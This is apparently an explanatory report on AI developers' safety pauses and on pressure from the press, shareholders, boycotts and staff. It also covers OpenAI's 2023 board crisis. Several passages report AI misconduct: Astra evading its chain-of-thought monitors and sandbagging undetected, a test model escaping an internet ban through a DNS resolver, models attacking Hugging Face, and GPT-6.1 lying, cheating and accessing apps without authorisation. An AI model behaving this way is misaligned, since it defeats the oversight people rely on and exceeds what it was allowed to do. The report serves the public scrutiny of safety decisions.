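Forlini described the length of the delay as "an unspecified amount of time". OpenAI had never published a release date, so outsiders can't work out how long the pause held Astra back. A spokesperson told Forlini that the limited release would also give OpenAI time to add computing capacity, because Astra was a very large model.

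Some coverage of the launch was very different from the coverage of the pause. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) led with a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most work. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the release to Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos and described OpenAI as trying to regain the initiative.

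### Whether the pause met its own terms

OpenAI had postponed its largest run until it had validated safeguards and more evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks to the test results the company had already published. In the simulation, monitors flagged Astra for serious misaligned behaviour about half as often as GPT-5.6 Sol.

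OpenAI relies partly on monitoring Astra's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes down as it works. The same document reports that Astra was better than Sol at controlling what it wrote there and less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and could sometimes get sabotage past the monitors. So although Astra seemed to behave better, OpenAI had become less able to check. The halved number of flags is weaker evidence of better behavior if Astra is also better at avoiding them.

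The safeguards soon failed more directly. On 20 September, 23 days after the large run restarted, a model that OpenAI was testing on an information-search task got around its internet ban. It used a DNS resolver, a service that looks up websites' numerical addresses, to send questions to a public chatbot. Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the improvements made after the Hugging Face attack had been insufficient.

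OpenAI therefore met the terms of the August pause as it understood them at the time. It did the work it had promised and published some results before releasing Astra. But the pause was also meant to validate the safeguards, and the escape showed that OpenAI had missed a gap in its network controls. Toner had described pacing as taking "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards. By that measure, the pause was probably too short for OpenAI's research systems.

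### The September delays

OpenAI announced a second pause on 25 September, with more specific conditions. It would resume training its most capable models once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had done more red-teaming, in which testers deliberately attack a system to find weaknesses.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company had barred internet access and assigned teams of AI agents to try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI said it had fixed. By its own account, the company met both conditions, but it didn't announce the restart until 23 October, so journalists had no chance before then to ask whether it was too early.

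Some outside evidence existed by then. The day before that announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitors. OpenAI said it had patched the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

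During the second pause, OpenAI also withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. Press reports differed on whether this was a delay (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*) or a cancellation (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*). Beaumont quoted OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Gangwar's headline mentioned only the misconduct, which made the model sound criminal.

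The words "delay" and "cancellation" also lead to different judgements about whether the decision lasted. A delay ends when the company releases the model, while a cancellation should be permanent. OpenAI moved on to another version and published that version's safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), on 17 November. It seems to have cancelled one version and delayed the product line by at least several weeks.

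### How the reports compare

The table shows how six reports presented four of these decisions. The last column lists facts that would have changed a reader's impression, including some the company had not disclosed.

| Report | Words in the headline | Suggested motive | People quoted | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian on GPT-2 | "too dangerous to release" | Responsibility | OpenAI staff | From the headline, the smaller public version |
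| Enterprise AI World on Anthropic's pledge | "Rolls Back" amid Pentagon threats | Government pressure | Anthropic's Jared Kaplan, METR's Chris Painter | The policy's existing right of revision |
| Semafor on Anthropic's pledge | "eases" restrictions | Fear of losing speed | An Anthropic executive, a board member | The new promise to delay in some cases |
| Axios on the August pause | "blinks first" | Loss of nerve | Altman, Toner, Freedman, a startup founder | The two-week pause was already over |
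| Forlini on the August pause | "paused" after a hack | Response to an accident | OpenAI's chief scientist, Hugging Face's chief executive | How the hack happened |
| Beaumont on GPT-6.1 Astra | "delays" over security concerns | Safety | OpenAI's Saachi Jain | Test results |

Most of these quotations come from company staff, understandably, since they know most about the decision. As a result, the company's explanation usually comes with evidence, while a sceptical explanation often appears only as a phrase in a headline. None of the six reports quoted an investor, even though investors' reactions were one of the main reasons to doubt that the caution would last.

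One of the more useful comments came from Painter, who thought Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with AI's capabilities. If he is right, the company dropped the promise partly because the promise had become likely to affect its decisions.

### The charge that caution is marketing

Critics have accused AI companies of advertising their products by calling them dangerous, as researchers said of GPT-2, and of calling for a slowdown for business reasons. EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), republished from The Conversation, asks whether the September call was a "strategic retreat". It suggests that a pause could delay strict laws, burden smaller competitors with expensive standards, give the leading companies time to earn profits, and provide an excuse if their models had stopped improving.

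The last suggestion, that the company's models had reached a plateau, fits the evidence badly. Less than two weeks before the article, OpenAI released Astra, which scored 66% with the standard set of tools on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar situations. OpenAI's previous best model scored 7.8%.

The claim about avoiding laws is also doubtful, at least for Anthropic. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei asked for federal legislation in November and wanted states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas. A company trying to escape regulation would ask for the opposite. But the part of the accusation about holding back competitors is plausible, and Amodei's proposals don't rule it out. A large company can want strict laws because its smaller rivals would struggle to comply, and limits on chip exports would hold back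 Chinese competitors.

Evidence about motive is useful only if one motive makes it more likely than the other does. In terms of probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance of the evidence if sincere ÷ chance if marketing)

Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be marketing itself. A dramatic warning might have an 80% chance of appearing if the company is sincere and a 90% chance if it is marketing. Seeing the warning changes the odds of sincerity to 0.8 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 0.89, or a probability of about 47%, which is barely different from where the observer started. Suppose the company instead publishes a test result that makes its product look worse, which has a 40% chance if it is sincere and a 10% chance if it is marketing. The observer should then put the probability of sincerity at 80%. These percentages are made up, but they show why a dramatic warning can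 be much weaker evidence of sincerity than an unflattering test result.

OpenAI's behaviour looks fairly sincere by this standard, with some exceptions. It didn't need to publish for marketing purposes that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors, or that its August improvements had left a gap. It also finished the August pause before describing it, which would be unusual for advertising. But the company promoted the model's abilities in the same week it warned about them, when its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters at the launch that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI model.

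The best evidence about a cautious decision is how much the company gave up for it, but outsiders rarely know this. Experts told Forlini that the computing needed to investigate the Hugging Face attack probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is very little for a company that had been trying to raise $30 billion. The lost research time and sales would be a much better measure, but OpenAI has described them only as "great". A figure for Astra's delay would be more useful than another statement of values.

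The timing of Anthropic's November delay is ambiguous too. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted it, and it came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when a delay could upset the new shareholders. But an earlier announcement might have lowered the offering price, so a cynic would say that Anthropic waited until it had the shareholders' money.

Anthropic's later behaviour could help settle whether the delay is marketing. Marketing becomes a poor explanation if a rival releases a better model in December and Anthropic still waits until its safety work is done, or if outside evaluators publish an unfavourable report and Anthropic extends the delay. If Anthropic resumes as soon as it falls behind, its critics will have a stronger case, although a sincere company might do the same if it believed that falling behind was dangerous.

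### Whether mixed motives make a decision less durable

A company can want to prevent an accident and also want good publicity, loyal researchers or time to install more computers. Yet journalists often treat a commercial benefit as proof that the stated safety reason is false. Whether mixed motives weaken a decision depends on how they combine.

Suppose a company has a safety reason and a commercial reason for a delay, and each has a 30% chance of disappearing within a year, independently of the other. If either reason is enough to sustain the delay, it ends only when both disappear:

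0.3 × 0.3 = 9%

If the company needs both reasons, the delay ends when either disappears:

1 − (0.7 × 0.7) = 51%

If safety were the only reason, the chance would be 30%. A commercial motive can therefore make caution last much longer or end much sooner, depending on whether it is an extra reason for caution or a requirement for it. In practice, the reasons aren't independent. For example, a rival's release can raise the commercial cost of waiting and also lead managers to think that waiting is pointless.

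Some commercial reasons for caution also last longer than others. OpenAI's shortage of computing capacity supported a limited release of Astra only until the company added machines. The wish to keep safety researchers should last longer, because the company will need them for every later model. Good press is probably the least reliable support. It tends to come when a company announces caution, and a company that mainly wants praise has less reason to continue once the coverage ends.

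Anthropic's new rule on delays is of the fragile type. The company must delay only while its leaders believe both that it is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. A rival could end this duty by releasing a better model, even though that would not make Anthropic's model any safer.

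## Campaigns by shareholders, the public and employees

Shareholders can campaign over an AI company's decisions by withholding votes and capital, the public by withholding business and goodwill, and employees by refusing to work. Research on other industries suggests that campaigners win mainly when they get a more powerful group, such as large funds or regulators, to act. The best AI example is OpenAI's 2025 decision to keep its nonprofit in control, which probably owed more to two state attorneys general than to bad publicity.

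### Hedge funds and responsible companies

An activist hedge fund buys a small stake in a listed company and presses its managers for changes that should raise the share price, such as cost cuts or a sale. If they refuse, it may run its own candidates for the board. *Why Activist Hedge Funds Target Socially Responsible Firms* (DesJardine, Marti and Durand, 2020) examines which companies these funds choose, focusing on corporate social responsibility (CSR), meaning what a company does voluntarily for the environment, its workers or the public.

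The researchers' data covered 506 American campaigns between 2000 and 2016. According to Institutional Investor's *Activist Hedge Funds Can Smell Greenwashing*, a company's chance of becoming a target rose from 3% to 5% when its CSR score was two standard deviations above average. In Rotterdam School of Management's *Why activist hedge funds are a problem for CSR*, Marti describes this as "almost twice as likely", which slightly overstates a rise of two thirds. If the scores follow a normal distribution, only about one company in 44 scores that high.

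In The New York Times' *Companies that spend on social causes risk hedge fund challenge* (2020), DesJardine attributes the link between CSR spending and being targeted by hedge funds to the funds seeing such spending as a sign of waste and of managers who don't care enough about short-term returns. The link was stronger in industries where CSR was rare, and at companies whose financial communication was vague. Responsible companies may also attract hedge funds for other reasons, such as having more spare cash, but later research that matched targets with similar companies found the same link, even for funds with social objectives of their own.

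Campaigns also seem to change what companies do. In separate 2020 research, DesJardine and Durand found that companies' social performance and investment fell in the years after a campaign, while the gain in market value was short-lived.

Marti's main example is the French food company Danone. Its chief executive, Emmanuel Faber, lost his job in March 2021 after activist investors pressed for new leadership. Less than a year earlier, shareholders had voted almost unanimously to write a social purpose into the company's statutes. The investors also had an ordinary financial complaint, because Danone's shares had done worse than its rivals'.

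A hedge fund could likewise interpret a safety delay as a sign that managers have stopped caring about returns. The finding about vague communication suggests that a developer can make it harder for a fund to call the delay wasteful, though not impossible, by explaining what it costs, what it is for and what will end it.

### Engine No. 1 at ExxonMobil

Activist investors can also make a company pay more attention to a long-term risk. In December 2020, a new investment firm, Engine No. 1, began a campaign at the oil company ExxonMobil with about 0.02% of its shares, worth roughly $40 million. It argued that Exxon had invested badly and had no credible plan for a world that burned less oil. In May 2021, shareholders elected three of its four candidates to Exxon's 12-member board.

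Engine No. 1 had too few votes to do this alone. It needed BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, which together held about a fifth of Exxon's shares, and each backed some of its candidates. Exxon had lost $22 billion in 2020, so the three firms could support the campaign on purely financial grounds.

The new directors had a limited effect on Exxon's business. In January 2022 the company set a goal of net zero emissions from its own operations by 2050, but the goal excluded emissions from the fuel its customers burn, which make up most of the total. In 2023 it agreed to buy Pioneer, a large American oil producer, for about $60 billion.

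Large index funds might support an AI delay that a developer's other shareholders would reject, because they also own shares in the companies an accident would hurt. In the earlier example, a delay cost the developer $500 million and its customers $300 million, and prevented $2 billion of expected damage. Suppose that half of this damage would have fallen on listed companies, that all the customers were listed, and that a fund owns 5% of every listed company. The fund's gain is

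0.05 × ($1,000 million − $800 million) = $10 million

although the developer itself loses money. This is a good argument for caution in theory, but fund managers would have to believe the estimate of the risk. At Exxon they could point to losses that had already happened.

### Shareholder proposals on AI

Shareholders can also campaign without buying a large stake. American rules let small investors put a proposal to a vote at the company's annual meeting. Someone who has held shares for three years needs only $2,000 worth to do this. Nearly all such proposals are advisory, so the board can ignore them even if most votes support them.

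Shareholder votes in 2024 showed considerable support for more disclosure about AI. At Apple, 37.5% of votes backed a request from the AFL-CIO, an American federation of trade unions, for a report on how the company used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed. At Microsoft in December, about 36% supported a report on how the company obtained data to train AI. Proposals about misinformation from generative AI received roughly 18% at Alphabet and 17% at Meta. At Amazon, only about 10% of votes backed a new board committee on AI.

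The low figures at Alphabet and Meta are misleading, because their founders hold special shares with ten votes each. Mark Zuckerberg controlled about 61% of the votes at Meta, so a proposal he opposed could get at most 39%. If everybody voted, support among the other shareholders was

17% ÷ 39% ≈ 44%

Some shareholders didn't vote, so support among those who did was probably higher. Larry Page and Sergey Brin had about 51% of the votes at Alphabet, so the 18% support there amounts to about 37% of the votes they didn't hold (18 ÷ 49). Support outside the founders' holdings was therefore similar to support at Apple and Microsoft. But founder control also protects Alphabet and Meta from hedge funds. If Mark Zuckerberg wanted to delay a model, no fund could outvote him.

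None of these proposals asked a company to delay or withhold a model. Investors who want a report on misinformation may still oppose a decision that costs revenue. A proposal to delay a particular model might never reach a vote, because companies can leave proposals about their "ordinary business" off the ballot, and that often includes decisions about products.

The US securities regulator, the SEC, has also made it easier for companies to exclude shareholder proposals. In January 2024 its staff refused to let Apple exclude the AFL-CIO's proposal, but in February 2025 they issued guidance that gave companies more room to argue that a proposal concerned ordinary business or was too detailed. That November they announced they would stop judging most requests to exclude proposals for the 2025–26 season. A company that said it had a reasonable basis for excluding a proposal could get a letter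 saying the staff did not object. An investor who disagreed could sue, but few would pay for a lawsuit over an advisory vote.

### Protests and share prices

People who own no shares in a company can try to influence its shareholders. Between 1962 and 1990, The New York Times reported 342 protests against listed American companies for which daily share prices are available. From 20 days before each protest to five days after it, the companies' shares returned an average of 1.03% less than expected. Over the day before the protest and the day itself, the shortfall was 0.27%.

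The 26-day figure probably exaggerates the effect of protests. When researchers removed protests that coincided with other important company news, the average loss over 26 days fell to 0.40%, so that news may account for more than half of the original figure. The two-day loss hardly changed, at 0.30%, or $300 million for a company worth $100 billion.

Returns were about 4 percentage points lower after protests about workers than after other protests, and about 5.6 points lower after protests about consumers. Each extra paragraph of coverage in The New York Times was associated with a further loss of about 0.1 points. Neither the size of the crowd nor an accompanying boycott made a clear difference. Companies that had received more press coverage in the previous year lost less, perhaps because investors already knew a lot about them.

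These results suggest that protests over AI safety will have little direct effect on share prices. Most such protests concern the public at large, not a company's workers or customers, and the press already covers the leading AI companies heavily. Share prices also show only what investors did, not whether managers then changed a policy.

Protesters have occasionally helped to stop a technology they considered dangerous. In the 1970s and 1980s, local campaigners opposed a nuclear power plant at Shoreham, New York. Public opinion had favoured the project, but after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island the campaigners shifted the debate from energy to emergency planning. Delays and rising costs eventually forced the utility to abandon the plant. However, the plant needed official approval to operate, and no AI developer needs a comparable licence to release a model.

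### When boycotts win concessions

King (2008), in *A Political Mediation Model of Corporate Response to Social Movement Activism*, argued that boycotts threaten a company's sales and reputation mostly through media attention. Using newspaper reports of American boycotts from 1990 to 2005, King found that companies were more likely to concede when the boycott attracted heavy coverage or when their reputation or sales had already declined.

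Lost sales from the boycott seem to matter less. King later compared what people said with what they bought, and found no difference in purchases between those who believed they had joined a boycott and those who did not support it. Kellogg Insight's *In an Era of Easy Outrage, When Should Brands Take a Stand?* quotes him as saying that it is the "negative spotlight" that makes companies listen.

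OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon in February 2026 fits this account fairly well. The company amended the agreement after a wave of criticism but kept the Pentagon as a customer. However, some people did switch to Claude, and switching chatbots is easier than changing where you shop because it only takes a download. Consumer boycotts could therefore do more damage in AI than in the industries King studied.

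A company can also respond to a boycott by improving its image without giving the boycotters what they want. One way is to dilute the criticism with what McDonnell and King call prosocial claims, which are public statements of the company's commitment to widely shared values. In their 2013 study of 221 boycotts, companies made more of these claims after a boycott began, especially when it attracted a lot of media attention. McDonnell also found that boycotts and protests led highly reputable companies to raise their charitable giving by up to 30%, according to Georgetown University's *Boycotts Convince Highly Reputable Companies to Increase Giving*.

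An AI company criticized for releasing a model too early could do the same by funding safety research at universities. The money might be useful, but it would not delay the model's release. The simplest check is whether the company has changed what people complained about.

Even an evasive response to a campaign can change how a company behaves later, because a committee created for appearances still gives people the job of dealing with the issue. Evidence from 300 large American companies between 1993 and 2009 suggests that boycotts led companies to set up board committees on social responsibility and publish reports, and that these companies later became more receptive to shareholders' social proposals.

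A good reputation can also attract campaigners. *Good Firms, Good Targets* (King and McDonnell, 2015) found that companies that cultivated a socially responsible image were more likely to face boycotts, perhaps because their lapses are more noticeable. Anthropic is exposed in this way. When it dropped its promise to pause training, critics could quote years of its own statements, but they could not have criticized a developer for dropping a promise it had never made. This could discourage companies from making promises at all, but it also makes existing promises harder to break.

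### The campaign over OpenAI's nonprofit

In December 2024, OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit would own shares in the new company but would no longer control it. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and SoftBank could halve its $40 billion investment if OpenAI did not finish the change by the end of 2025.

Several groups opposed the plan for different reasons. More than 50 California charities and labour groups formed a coalition, later known as EyesOnOpenAI, whose leaders included the San Francisco Foundation. Its members mostly wanted to protect assets that belonged to a charity. In April 2025, former OpenAI employees, law professors and AI researchers published an open letter called Not For Private Gain, which Page Hedley, a former policy and ethics adviser at OpenAI, helped to organise. The signers were more concerned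 about who would control very powerful AI. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now ran a competitor, was suing to stop the change and had offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets.

Most of these opponents had no power to block the plan, because state attorneys general can sue to enforce a charity's purpose but members of the public generally can't. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so the two states' attorneys general, Kathy Jennings and Rob Bonta, both had authority over it. Either could have asked a court to block the transfer of control, insisted that the nonprofit receive full value for what it gave up, or sought to remove directors who had neglected their duties. Even an unsuccessful lawsuit could have delayed the restructuring past SoftBank's deadline.

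OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control after all. It said it decided this after hearing from civic leaders and talking to the two attorneys general. It still planned to create the public benefit corporation, and it completed the restructuring on 28 October, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it.

| Kept or added | Given up |
|---|---|
| The nonprofit appoints the company's directors and can remove them | The cap on investors' profits, which was 100 times their money for the earliest investors |
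| On safety and security, directors must consider only the company's mission | The nonprofit's right to all profits above the cap |
| A safety committee under the nonprofit can stop a release | Full ownership of the company's future upside, in exchange for about a quarter of the shares |
| OpenAI must give the attorneys general notice of major changes | |

The nonprofit board's control over the company was weaker than it sounds, because almost the same people sat on both boards. A nonprofit board will rarely overrule a company board with the same members.

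Legal power probably explains most of the reversal. OpenAI's investors were pushing in the opposite direction, and critics had attacked the company's commercial turn for years without changing its structure. Jennings had also told a court in December 2024 that she was reviewing the plan, before the coalition and the open letter had gained much attention, so the campaign can't have started her review. The final terms also support this explanation. OpenAI made concessions on control and safety oversight, which the attorneys general had made conditions of their consent, but not on the profit caps, which campaigners also wanted to keep.

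Publicity still had some effect. Attorneys general are elected and have small staffs for overseeing charities, so they may be reluctant to fight a rich company over something few voters have noticed. The campaigners gave them legal arguments, accounts from former employees and a reason to expect public support. Without the campaign, the two offices might have settled for a larger payment to the nonprofit and let it give up control. Hermitage used the press similarly in Russia, where coverage worked partly by forcing regulators to act.

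### Employees ask for a slower pace

Because AI researchers are hard to replace, employees could in principle put more pressure on a company than protesters can. OpenAI's staff threatened to resign together in November 2023, but the largest employee campaign since then, a statement published on 28 July 2026, involved no such threat. In it, staff at several AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta among the signers' employers. The number of signers later reached 1,171, about a third of whom (394) worked at OpenAI.

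The signers of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argued that every company and country faced intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked the technical and governance tools to slow down together. They therefore addressed the government rather than asking their own employers to slow down, so no company had to do anything in response.

Senior managers signed too, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Their signatures probably made it safer for junior staff to sign. But employees can hardly use a statement to pressure a chief executive who has already signed it.

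The statement's main value may have been to show people what their colleagues thought. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that he had signed because it would help establish "common knowledge" that AI companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favours slowing down may keep quiet if everyone else seems to want to go faster. Once more than a thousand people have signed publicly, that researcher knows that others agree and that managers know it too.

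The statement clearly gave companies the term "pacing", which OpenAI used for its August pause and Amodei used in his September essay. It is much less clear that the statement caused either decision. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in August, which gave the company a reason to pause whether or not its employees had signed anything. The government was less receptive than the companies, and in September President Trump rejected the similar call from company leaders.

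### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Around the end of September 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that examined it. Wang helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. According to the three researchers, Wang coined the term "pacing".

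OpenAI said on 1 October that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. It later told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026), but it did not say publicly what each person had done. On 9 October it called the matter a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

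Later in the month, Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* reported that OpenAI suspected the three of leaking model designs to an outside expert through Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had set messages to disappear in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. OpenAI already had reason to worry about secrecy because police had recently arrested one of its engineers on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

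The researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies published on 8 October, Korbak, Wang and Balesni defend their conduct. Korbak and Wang described the reasons OpenAI had given them in separate social media posts, which Forlini quotes or summarises. Together, the letter and the posts give this account:

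- Korbak wrote in his post that OpenAI told him the reason was how he had communicated with METR, and that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing the rules for the investigation while he worked on it.
- Wang wrote in her post that the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. She said the company had given her access for recruiting and that she had asked the IT department to remove it. According to the letter, she opened a sensitive message by accident and reported this within minutes.
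- Balesni, according to the letter, was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models monitorable. It says he removed sensitive details before sharing documents, kept his managers informed, and believed senior leaders supported the work.

All three also deny giving The Information, a technology news outlet, the material for its September article about Astra being harder to monitor. They say the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits.

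Outsiders can't tell which account is right. A company has good reason to protect its model designs, and it can't check what its staff shared if the messages have disappeared. But many people use disappearing messages for ordinary privacy, so using them is weak evidence of a leak. OpenAI may have had evidence that it could not publish without revealing the same secrets. Its explanation would be more convincing if it had given the researchers its reasons in writing. Korbak says he heard the reasons in his case only in a conversation, and the three say the company never asked them about a board memo that colleagues believed they had shared.

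The dismissals could weaken future caution even if OpenAI was right about the three, because staff who don't know what their colleagues did wrong may avoid talking to outside evaluators. Korbak and colleagues therefore asked OpenAI to write clear rules for working with outside safety groups. They also feared that the company would use the dismissals as a reason to end its work with METR, but in November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside evaluators, including METR. OpenAI can redact confidential information from the evaluators' reports and ask them to delay publication.

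On 29 October, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives took up the case in a letter to Altman. They asked him to promise not to dismiss people who share safety information, and to keep the pause on OpenAI's most capable models until independent oversight was in place (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had already resumed training on 1 October, so at least part of the pause was over. The House members were also in the minority party and had little power to make the company agree.

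The same letter contains some of the best evidence on how much influence safety staff have inside a company. The lawmakers, citing The New York Times, wrote that two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the Hugging Face attack that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. If the report is accurate, the employees identified the problem correctly but could not slow the schedule, and OpenAI paused only after its models had broken into another company.

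## How directors give way: OpenAI in November 2023

A board can dismiss a chief executive, but its choice of replacement will last only if the company's staff and funders accept it. On 17 November 2023, four directors of OpenAI removed Sam Altman, and four days later they agreed to take him back. Nobody had the legal power to overrule them, but they gave way, mainly because almost all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft. The directors' refusal to explain themselves increased the staff's opposition, although a fuller explanation probably wouldn't have saved the decision. People who were involved still disagree about whether the removal had much to do with AI safety.

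### What directors have to lose

Outside directors sit on a company's board without working there, and usually have a main job elsewhere. They may worry less about the company's losses than about being known for a public failure, because they can then lose other board seats and their standing in their profession.

Suraj Srinivasan measured this harm in a 2005 study of 409 American companies that had corrected their published earnings. Where the company had overstated its profits, 48% of outside directors left within three years, compared with 33% at similar companies that had performed equally badly. Directors of the overstating companies also lost about a quarter of their seats on other boards. Lawsuits and regulators did them little harm by comparison. Eliezer Fich and Anil Shivdasani found in 2007 that outside directors were no more likely than usual to leave a company's board after shareholders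 sued it for fraud, but they held fewer seats on other boards.

Both studies are about directors who failed to stop managers from doing wrong. A director who dismisses a popular chief executive has done almost the opposite, which could help or hurt their career. Some companies want directors with a record of independence, but many chief executives would rather not have such a director on their board.

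Directors can fear a lawsuit even if they expect to win it. *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced* (Robison, 2023) reports that an OpenAI lawyer told director Helen Toner that the company might collapse, and that she would breach her legal duties if she didn't resign immediately. Toner called this an intimidation tactic. The lawyer's argument was weaker than it would have been at an ordinary company, because directors of a nonprofit owe their duty to its mission.

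Directors also need employees to see their authority as legitimate. They can appoint a chief executive on their own, but they rely on employees to train models and run data centres, and those employees are free to leave.

### Independence on paper

Analysts can also pressure boards, though the boards may change only in appearance. Westphal and Graebner (2010, *A Matter of Appearances*) found that companies that analysts had rated poorly made their boards look more independent without giving them any more control over management. Chief executives also assured analysts that their boards were watching management closely. Analysts then rated the companies more favourably.

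*Keeping up appearances* (Amble, 2010) describes a study of 1,300 chief executives, directors and analysts. Intensive efforts by a chief executive made an upgrade 36% more likely and a downgrade 45% less likely. If an analyst had started with a 10% chance of upgrading the company and a 20% chance of downgrading it, these would become 13.6% and 11%. Many of the new directors were the chief executive's friends. When asked, analysts agreed that such friendships could matter but said they didn't look into them.

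Some companies went further and recruited the analysts. Cohen, Frazzini and Malloy (2008), in *Hiring Cheerleaders*, studied analysts who joined the boards of companies they had covered. Before they were appointed, 82% of their recommendations were to buy, compared with about 57% for other analysts.

OpenAI's board in 2023 was independent enough to dismiss its chief executive, but its members had little experience of running a board, as one of them later testified. The board also had no record of good judgement to reassure staff and investors who had never heard its reasons for the dismissal.

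### Four signatures

Three directors had left OpenAI's board earlier in 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. The company's rules let a majority of directors remove a colleague in writing, without warning or a meeting. With six directors, that took four votes instead of five. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, testified in October 2025 that he had been thinking for at least a year about proposing Altman's removal. He had waited until most of the board was no longer obviously friendly to Altman.

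Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo at the independent directors' request, accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting executives against one another. Most, perhaps all, of the screenshots in it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared leaks. He also thought Altman would find a way to end the discussions if he heard about them. Sutskever didn't check the claims with the other people named in the memo.

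On 16 November, Sutskever, Toner, Adam D'Angelo and Tasha McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* (Field, 2026). D'Angelo ran the question-and-answer site Quora, McCauley was a technology entrepreneur and Toner worked at a Georgetown University research centre. None of the three held shares in OpenAI, so they had no money of their own at stake in its valuation.

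OpenAI (2023) announced the decision the next day, a Friday. The board said that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it and that this hindered its ability to do its job, but it gave no examples. Microsoft learned of the dismissal about a minute before the public did, and other investors had no warning.

Even so, the first day went fairly well for the directors. Microsoft announced that it remained committed to "Mira and their team" (O'Brien, 2023). But the directors had also removed Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, as chairman of the board. He resigned within hours, and three senior researchers followed him.

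### From Saturday to Tuesday

By Saturday, investors including Microsoft, Thrive Capital, Sequoia and Tiger Global were pressing for Altman's return. Thrive, a venture capital firm, was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion, and the dismissal put the sale in doubt. At that price, an employee who owned 0.01% of the company had shares worth $8.6 million.

The directors reportedly agreed in principle to resign and let Altman return, then missed the deadline for doing so. Sutskever testified that they also explored an alternative that weekend, holding a call with Anthropic's leaders about a merger that would have put Anthropic in charge of OpenAI. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended quickly.

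On Sunday, Altman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate. Murati now wanted to rehire him, so the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video-streaming site Twitch. He was OpenAI's third chief executive in three days. In a second statement, which Murati refused to sign, the board stood by its decision and again cited Altman's lack of transparency.

Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI group and would give a job to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. On Monday, OpenAI staff sent the directors a letter demanding that they all resign, that the board appoint two new independent directors, and that Altman and Brockman return. Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves* reported nearly 500 signatures. South China Morning Post's *Nearly all OpenAI staff threaten to go to Microsoft unless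 board quits* later reported more than 700, and the total reached 745 of about 770 employees, or 97%.

Murati's name came first on the letter. Sutskever also signed it, and wrote publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the board's actions. Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board.

### What each side could carry out

Some of these people could act within hours, and others had threats that would have taken months. The table gives rough timings.

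| Party | What it could do | How soon | What held it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| The directors | Keep Altman out and appoint someone else | Immediately | They needed staff who would work for the new chief executive |
| Thrive Capital | Withdraw from the share purchase | Immediately, since the sale had not closed | It wanted the shares |
| Microsoft | Hire Altman and the staff who followed him | Offers within days, a working laboratory in weeks or months | Its own investment in OpenAI would lose value |
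| Staff | Resign together | "Imminently", according to their letter | They would probably lose the share sale |
| Customers | Move to another supplier | Weeks | They would have to adapt their software |
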